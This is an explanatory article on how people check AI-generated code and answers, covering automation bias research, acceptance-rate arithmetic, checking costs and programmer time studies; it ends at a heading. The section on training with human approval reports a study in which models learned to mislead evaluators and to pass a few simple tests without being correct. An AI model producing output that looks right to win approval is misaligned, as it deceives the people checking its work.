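# Checking AI-generated code and answers: the time it takes and when people over-trust

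## What it means to check a model's output, and what automation bias is

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, produce text and program code in reply to a request. Some of that output is wrong, and wrong output often reads as well as correct output, so users have to find out whether it is correct and fit for its purpose. This is called verification, or checking. The verification burden is the time and mental effort this takes, including any checking a user does after accepting the output. Users can also skip checking or do it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking or judgement. Psychologists were studying it in pilots long before people used language models.

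### Suggestions, chat answers and finished work

Programmers see model output in three forms. A suggestion is a piece of code that an assistant displays in the editor while the programmer types, for the programmer to accept or reject. A chat answer is longer and mixes explanation with code, and the user takes whatever seems useful. People who never program mostly use models through chat. The third form is the work of a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and completes multi-step programming tasks. The agent's user often receives a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compares working with suggestions and chat to pair programming, where two people write code together, and working with an agent to having a fellow engineer.

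*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates the era of inline suggestions to 2021–2023 and the era of agents to 2025 onwards, with chat in between. According to *Agentic Education* (2026), agents changed the developer's role from driver to reviewer. The products have since converged (Copilot now has an agent mode), so one person may check all three kinds of output in the same tool. The checking still differs a good deal, because a programmer reads an inline suggestion with the surrounding code already in mind, whereas an agent may change files the reviewer has never opened.

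### What a check can ask

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that lists the customers who signed up in the last 30 days. The code might call a database function that does not exist. It might run but omit everyone who signed up on the first of those days. Or it might do exactly what the programmer asked but include the company's own test accounts, which the programmer wanted left out and forgot to mention.

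A person checking a model's output can look at whether it refers to real things, whether it is correct, and whether it is what the user wanted. *Automation Bias*, a short web guide for people who work with agents, mentions a failure of each kind: invented programming interfaces, subtle logic errors, and a solution to the wrong problem. Chat answers fail in the same ways. A legal answer may cite a case that does not exist, a real case that does not support the point, or a case that supports the point but comes from the wrong country.

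Some answers take more effort to check than others. Whether a function exists is often a checkable result, meaning one that a fixed procedure can confirm or refute with little effort, such as opening the stated line or running the compiler (the program that translates source code into something a machine can run). A language server, a program that analyses source code by the rules of its language and answers an editor's queries, handles questions of this kind. Checking correctness usually takes more effort. The user has to run the code on well-chosen cases or reason through it, and compare it with a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. No compiler can settle whether the specification matches what the user wanted, because the wish about test accounts exists only in the user's head until the user writes it down.

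Reading the output through gives a little evidence about all of this, but a quick reading is best at detecting surface plausibility, which is how correct the output looks, whether or not it is. Tidy formatting and sensible names increase surface plausibility but aren't evidence that the logic is right.

### From control rooms and cockpits

Research on people who check machines began in settings where the machines were expensive. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stayed on to watch them. Its central irony is that a company installs the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well.

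Bainbridge saw two obstacles to monitoring a computer. First, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Second, the computer uses more variables, and processes them faster, than the operator can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Making operators keep a log to hold their attention does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

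Her point about acceptability applies fairly well to generated code. The half-hour limit is less applicable, at least to suggestions, because a programmer who sees a new one every few moments has frequent events to respond to. The limit seems to fit someone reading a long run of agent output that is nearly all fine better.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who still do the rest of it.

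The term automation bias comes from cockpit research of the same decade. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. They applied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a short cut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These errors are of two kinds. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when an agent's summary lists no problems and the reviewer doesn't look for any.

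### One experiment in detail

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple flight simulation in eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They gave most of their attention to a joystick task, keeping a marker lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into the red, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never would. By design, the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

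Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, its users got about 83 right and the other group about 72. On the 12 where it failed, the reported averages imply 5.6 right with the aid and 11.8 without. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does, and in a laboratory a failure does no harm. Automation can be worth having even when it produces automation bias, and people who quote the 65% on its own tend to leave that out.

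Automation bias also affects professionals, not just students with course credit at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a trial with pilots in a more realistic simulator, in which virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Yet the same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

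Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every directive, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Explaining commission and omission errors to students in advance reduced commission errors, from an average of 3.84 wrong directives followed out of six after ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

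None of these percentages is an estimate for programmers. The students could check the aid's message by glancing at gauges they knew to be perfect. A person with a page of generated code usually has no such reference and must write a test, find the documentation or trace the logic by hand. Skipping that work is more understandable than ignoring a gauge, but it is also harder to correct.

### Complacency, trust and reliance

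Automation bias is often confused with complacency, which is monitoring a system too little, typically because it has worked well for a while. The two overlap because complacency can also produce omission errors. But automation bias also includes following the machine even with contrary evidence in view.

Skitka concluded from the first experiment that automation bias is not a general tendency to complacency, since students without the aid missed almost nothing. The comparison shows that the aid caused the lapse, but not whether the aided students stopped looking at the gauges or looked and deferred to the aid. Skitka designed further studies to separate those explanations for commission errors. The distinction matters because a reminder to look may help someone who is not looking but will do little for someone who looks and then discounts what is there.

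*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because an operator may trust a system and have no time to engage it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

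By that standard, Skitka's students did not overtrust their aid. Its directives were correct 94% of the time, and the students estimated about 82% on average, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and reaches much the same view.

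### Four outcomes, and what an acceptance rate hides

Output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on advice about used-car prices, use these names for the four combinations:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) |
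| **Output is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

Over-reliance, then, is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Someone can do plenty of both.

The figure that companies can most easily collect is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that the programmer accepts. At the company ZoomInfo, for example, developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, a result cited in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025). It is tempting to read a low rate as a sign of careful checking and a high rate as a sign of carelessness. Invented counts show why neither reading is safe. Three programmers each see 100 suggestions, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong:

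| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 32 | 28 | 1 | 39 | 33% |
| Ben | 20 | 40 | 13 | 27 | 33% |
| Carl | 58 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 60% |

Ana and Ben have the same acceptance rate, but Ana let one wrong suggestion through and Ben let through thirteen. Ben accepted about one in three suggestions whether they were right or wrong, so his decisions were no better than chance. Carl has by far the highest acceptance rate and is the best checker of the three.

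The arithmetic is general. Let *p* be the share of output that is right, *h* the share of right output that the user accepts, and *f* the share of wrong output that the user accepts. Then

acceptance rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Over-reliance is *f*, the share of wrong outputs a user accepts, and under-reliance is 1 − *h*, the share of right outputs the user rejects. The overall acceptance rate depends on *f*, *h* and the model's accuracy, so it is not enough to work out all three. If a user accepts a larger share of right outputs than wrong ones, the acceptance rate will also rise when the model improves, even if the user checks exactly as before.

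The accuracy of the final result is a better measure, though it has the same weakness. If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts everything unread will also be right 95% of the time, despite total over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues point out that a gain in joint accuracy may mean that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, or only that they take more of the right advice.

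To measure over-reliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong and count how often people accepted them. Experimenters can plant errors for this purpose, but a company's usage logs do not show which outputs were wrong. A programmer may also accept a wrong line that he would have written himself, in which case the assistant changed nothing. To detect such cases, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a procedure in which participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then revise, but an editor's log does not record a first answer.

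Programmers sometimes practise deferred checking, which means accepting a suggestion first and examining it later, or never. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers ultimately kept only 52% of AI-generated suggestions. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and then deletes two hours later still counts as a success in the acceptance rate, though most of the work of checking it may happen during those two hours.

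## Why people check some output closely and let other output through

A programmer who asks an AI for a function that lists recent customers could read the code once, try it on a few dates, or spend the afternoon writing tests. Testing every suggestion that thoroughly would take longer than writing the code by hand. So people choose how much to check, and some of what looks like carelessness may be an attempt to save time. They may choose badly, though, because they rarely know the quantities that the decision depends on.

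### What a check costs and what it saves

Let *q* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a particular check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it averts, and *c* the cost of the check. On average the check saves *q* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 5% of a model's functions contain an error, that a careful read finds 60% of these errors, and that each missed error leads to 120 minutes of debugging later. A careful read then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 120 = 3.6 minutes of debugging per function on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, the same read saves about 43 seconds. Few people can read an unfamiliar function carefully that quickly, so on these numbers a sensible programmer would stop reading the functions carefully.

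*L* is the loss averted by catching a mistake, which can differ a lot from how bad the mistake looks. The compiler will often reject a misspelt function name within seconds, so spotting it by eye saves almost no time. A query that exposes customers' addresses might take a team 40 hours to deal with. Even if only 1% of queries had such an error, a read that would catch 60% of these errors would save an average of 14.4 minutes per query.

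A check that finds nothing also makes the next check less useful. After an output passes, the chance that it still contains an error is *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*), or about 2.1% in the 5% example. A second check that found 60% of the remaining errors would save about 1.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the first. Rereading the same code in the same way would probably save even less, since the reader is likely to miss the same errors again.

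The value of checking also depends on whose time is counted. If the programmer would do only 30 of those 120 minutes of debugging and colleagues would do the rest, the first read is worth 0.9 minutes to the programmer and 3.6 to the team. Skipping a two-minute read may therefore make sense for the programmer even though it leaves the team worse off.

A check can be worth doing and the assistant can still waste time overall. It saves time only if

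prompting + waiting + checking + expected repair < doing the task unaided

A programmer might have a task that takes 30 minutes by hand. With an AI assistant, they might spend three minutes on the prompt, one waiting and eight checking. If one output in five needs a 25-minute repair, repairs add five minutes on average, bringing the total to 17. If the code is unfamiliar and checking takes 22 minutes, the total is 31, and the programmer would have been faster working alone. Skipping the check makes the assistant look much faster that day, but it increases the expected repair time, and the repair may come in another week and fall to someone else.

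### Cheaper checks in a maze

If people weigh effort in roughly this way, they should check more often when checking is easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants looked at a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the one that could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests, so participants had no reason to defer to it for being more accurate.

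Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations do not reduce over-reliance, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that the explanations in those studies had not made checking much easier than doing the task.

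People who saw only the suggestion over-relied on it more in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in small ones (10 by 10). The highlighted route made no measurable difference at either size, although the researchers had predicted that it would help in medium mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), the highlighted route did reduce over-reliance. The same route written as a list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, probably because tracing a long list of turns through a maze is a lot of work.

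In one version the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. The blue line made the route easier to check and also made the error almost impossible to miss, so the result does not separate the effect of *c* from that of *d*. Another study varied the benefit by paying 114 people one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the pay was higher. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay in return for an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for a written explanation.

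Except for the medium mazes, the results match what the inequality predicts. But the task was a game in which a wrong answer cost at most 50 cents, and the explanations were perfect, because the route exposed every mistake the AI made. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation may not expose a mistake.

### Which explanations let a person check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. To support this, they tabulated 29 results from published studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In three more, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. In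 the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification, and the pair did better than either alone.

The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public, so the evidence is weaker than if they had sorted the explanations first. Their account of why most explanations fail is still convincing. Explanations in these studies typically show which parts of the input influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a film review. In one of Fok and Weld's illustrations, the highlighted words are all praise, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighting shows how the AI reached its answer but not whether the answer is right. In other cases highlighting can settle the question, for example by marking the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace.

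They compare the useful cases to NP-complete problems, which seem to take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Mazes are similar for people. A valid route proves that the maze has an exit, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. A small change to the question can also make the check less useful. If someone asks which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them proves very little, and the person needs to see the shortest route to each.

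When a programmer runs a generated function that selects customers by date and gets the right customers for one date, that confirms one case. The model's explanation of why the function is correct may be accurate, but the programmer still has to check the function to find out.

### When rejecting an answer takes extra work

The inequality includes the effort of checking an output, but rejecting one takes effort too, since a programmer who turns down a suggestion usually has to write the code. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a mild form of this added effort in an experiment with 2,784 participants.

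Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had chosen the figures by hand. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

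The people who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and missed more of the wrong figures, which Beck and colleagues describe in their abstract as a loss of engagement. But the same people also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences, accuracy was the same in both groups. The extra work made people more willing to accept figures, whether right or wrong. How much harm this does depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether missing an error is worse than making a needless correction.

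The experiment also offered half the participants an extra 75 pence if they finished in the top 10% for accuracy. Unlike the bonus in the mazes, this had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small and most people could not win it. The difficulty of the task may also have mattered, since a bonus gives people more reason to find errors but does little for those who would not recognise them. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules.

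People spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds). Attitudes to AI made more difference than money. Among the roughly 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors than the sceptics. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if people who favour AI start with a lower estimate of *q*.

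### The case for skipping the check

The previous section defined over-reliance as accepting output that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard. They imagine a person who gets a task right 60% of the time and an AI that gets it right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, they should go with the AI, but under this definition their reliance is inappropriate whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather grade the strategy, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person.

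The two standards can give very different assessments of the same behavior. Using the earlier numbers, with an error rate of 1% and two minutes to read each function, reading 1,000 functions takes 2,000 minutes and prevents 720 minutes of debugging. A programmer who reads none of them saves 1,280 minutes overall but has an over-reliance rate of 100%.

Some evidence suggests that people in experiments skip checks because they have little reason to do them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Such workers benefit from finishing quickly. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that suited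 their work. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, but experts also check faster and recognise more errors, so we can't tell from this comparison whether having a stake made the difference. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message were also experts at their own job, but they were in a simulator, where no lives were at risk.

The main objection to this account is that users do not know *q*, the chance that the output is wrong, or *L*, the loss if it is. A programmer may know that a model is usually right without knowing the chance that this function is wrong, which is likely to be higher for an unusual calculation than for something the model has produced thousands of times. The loss is no easier to estimate. Leaving the test accounts in the customer list is harmless if the list feeds a rough weekly chart but expensive if it feeds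 the invoices, and whoever accepts the code may not know how the list will be used.

People can also be wrong about *d*. A programmer who doesn't understand a piece of code will usually fail to change it correctly, and will notice. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a person reviewing an AI's change gets no such signal, and can approve it while wrongly believing they understood it.

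Skipping checks also makes *q* harder to learn. The maze participants had practised with immediate feedback and had watched the AI fail on a fifth of the practice mazes, so they had some idea of its error rate. A programmer who accepts code unread learns only of errors that surface later and are traced back to the model. The programmer mistakes the other errors for successes and underestimates *q*, which makes the next check seem even less worthwhile. Users also learn about the model when they check its output, a benefit the inequality leaves out, so an occasional check can be worth doing even when *q* × *d* × *L* is smaller than *c*.

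People may not learn much from a few examples. The first three figures were all wrong for half of Beck and colleagues' participants and all right for the other half. This difference had no detectable effect on how participants treated the next seven. They may have already held firm beliefs about AI, or they may have judged each table separately.

The argument for skipping checks is strongest for someone who has measured how often the model fails at this kind of task and how much harm a failure does, but most users have only an impression of these.

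### What people go by instead

Much of that impression comes from how plausible the output looks. Tidy formatting and fluent prose are weak evidence that a colleague's logic is sound, because someone who took care over the presentation probably took care over the logic too. They are much weaker evidence when a model produced the work, but readers who have relied on them for years are unlikely to stop at once.

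Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) measured how much people can tell from the wording of an answer. Participants saw a question, the answer given by one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old) and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They had little besides the explanation to go on, because most had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up.

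The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these numbers. The researchers scored both using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of that information. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

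A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer (for GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones), but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that contained only a statement of confidence, a difference too small to mean much.

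Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, to see what effect matching would have. People's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting doubtful answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A user who knows the model is unsure knows where to check, but still cannot supply the right answer without knowing the subject. The questions were also harder for the models than everyday ones would be, because the researchers had picked them to cover the whole range of confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

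Honest wording also requires the model's confidence to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more recent commercial models and found that, on average, their confidence still exceeds their accuracy. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who trusted that confidence would check too little on hard tasks, where errors are most likely.

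### Training a model on people's approval

Developers can unintentionally strengthen misleading cues. They train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of answers that merely look right, this training rewards the model for producing them.

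Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF training without knowing which was which.

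The training made people approve more of the outputs while barely improving the outputs themselves. The evaluators made more mistakes, and in particular they approved more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
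| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. In the inequality, *c* stayed about the same and *d* fell. Some wrong programs passed all three to five of the tests an evaluator wrote. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators could not easily follow the code and had to rely on their tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

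Wen and colleagues trained the programming model without human ratings. They had noticed in a pilot study that people tend to judge a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated human approval fairly well, but it is cruder than what most developers would use.

A later replication casts doubt on the broader claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original code and found that it cut the reading passages very short during training. In 86% to 88% of the examples, the model could not have worked out the right answer from the text that was left. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound persuasive but not to be right. Wen's team told them it had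 limited the information deliberately to imitate rushed human judges, but the original paper does not mention this.

When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some other corrections, the problem disappeared, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups, the reading questions with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code for the programming task had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

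The table still shows how people judged those particular outputs, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The programming result is still worrying for anyone who checks code, whatever they think of RLHF. The training favoured programs that passed two easy tests, and evaluators who spent about nine minutes on each program approved nearly half of the wrong ones.

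### When errors become rare

Better models make fewer errors, and this changes how people check. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from vigilance research, which studies how well people watch for rare signals. The standard finding is that people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. In visual search studies, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

This could happen with model output in two ways. A user may decide to check less because *q* has fallen, as in the example where a careful read was worth only 43 seconds. Or the user may keep checking everything but do it less well, because the last fifty functions were fine and their attention has drifted, in which case *d* falls without the user intending it.

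In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an older model, of which 100 contain errors, and catches 80% of the errors, missing 20. A newer model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, catches 40% of them and misses 12. The share of errors missed has tripled, from 20% to 60%, but the number missed has fallen from 20 to 12.

Despite the 60%, the reviewer let through fewer errors with the newer model than with the older one. The number of errors that escape from *N* outputs is *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*), which rises only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate fell fivefold, so even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through 20 errors, the same number as before.

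The team can still end up worse off with the newer model. The remaining errors may be more serious than the ones that went away, and if each does twice the damage, 12 of them do more harm than the original 20. Or the team may be so pleased with the model that it accepts twice as many outputs, and 24 errors escape. Each error also takes longer to catch. If checking an output takes three minutes, the reviewer spends 3,000 minutes with either model, which is 37.5 minutes per error caught with the older model and 375 with the newer one. Given those figures, a manager might reasonably ask whether anyone should be reading all 1,000 outputs.

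None of the experiments described so far tested people on errors that rare. The AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes and about four of the seven emissions tables that counted, and Skitka's flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events. Researchers have a practical reason to make errors this frequent, since a participant who sees one error in an hour provides very little data. But the detection rates from these experiments may overstate how often people catch errors from a model that is nearly always right.

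The best current models nearly always answer simple questions correctly, but they are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

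These numbers don't estimate *q* for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, which matters little to someone checking code. The inconsistency matters more for users' habits, because people often see a model get one question right and then trust it with a similar one. On this test, even the best five models were inconsistent on about one family in seven.

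## How long programmers spend checking, and how they do it

A few researchers have measured checking time from screen recordings. Many more have used the easier method of asking programmers to estimate it, but people can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

### Twenty-one programmers label their own sessions

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed measurement in *Reading Between the Lines*, though it is now dated. They studied 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which offered only inline suggestions.

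The programmers all worked at one large company, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. Each had 20 minutes for a task such as adding a feature to an existing class or training a small machine-learning model, and they took about 12 minutes on average. Right afterwards, they watched a recording of their own screen. The researchers had divided it wherever Copilot displayed a suggestion or the programmer acted on one, and the programmer labelled each piece with an activity, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

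Labelling your own recording is tedious, but nobody else can tell whether you were checking a suggestion while you stared at it, planning the next function or thinking about something unrelated.

On average, checking Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of session time, more than any other activity. Writing new code came second at 14%. Checking was the largest activity for only six of the 21 programmers, though 20 of them spent at least 10% of the session on it. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3% of the time, and all activities involving Copilot, including waiting for it and writing prompts, took 51.5%.

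The study can't show whether Copilot saved or wasted time, because nobody did the tasks without it. Programmers would have done some of the thinking in that half of the session anyway, since reading a suggested loop also involves working out how the loop should go.

### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers in this study often put off checking a suggestion, meaning to come back to it. They labelled 61 pieces of the recordings as deferred checking.

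Programmers had sensible reasons to put off checking a suggestion until after they had accepted it. Copilot displayed suggestions in a single colour, and the editor added its usual colours only after the programmer accepted them. Copilot also tended to offer code a line at a time. In one session it suggested a line that called a function named `cost`, which did not exist yet, and the programmer could not usefully check the line until Copilot suggested the function later. Mozannar and colleagues had expected people to defer checking longer suggestions more often, but they found no significant difference in length between deferred suggestions and the rest.

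They then added up the time that programmers spent on each accepted suggestion, including any checking that followed the acceptance:

| | Checked before accepting | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Average checking time up to acceptance | 3.96 seconds | 3.25 seconds |
| Average checking time including later checks | 7.03 seconds | 15.21 seconds |
| Share that the programmer checked after accepting | 19% | 53% |
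| Share that the programmer went on to edit | 18% | 53% |

Deferred suggestions took more than twice as long to deal with as the others, but they look slightly quicker in an editor's log because it records only the time up to acceptance. A few long checks account for much of the 15.21-second mean; the median was 6.48 seconds.

Programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they had put off checking and 18% of those they had checked first. This could mean that putting off checks lets in more bad code, or that programmers put off checking suggestions they already saw as rough drafts. An edit can also reflect taste, and the researchers did not test whether the code was correct. Because acceptance rates miss this later work, Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

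### METR's trial with experienced developers

The Copilot study could not show whether the time spent checking was worth it, because that requires comparing similar tasks with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do.

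They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

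Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their estimates for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers report how many hours AI saves them.

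METR also labelled some of the screen recordings, keeping 74 after discarding unusable ones. In the 44 recordings of tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's outputs, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved the problem by hand.

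Checking can explain only part of the slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. If 9% of the 119 minutes goes to checking, that is about 11 minutes. Even if the developer could have safely skipped all of it, the task would still have taken 108 minutes. METR suggests, more tentatively, that AI slowed these developers down because they knew their code extremely well, while the AI did poorly on large, old projects full of unwritten conventions. The developers may also have kept using AI when it was slowing them down because they believed it was helping.

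### Why 22.4% and 9% are not comparable

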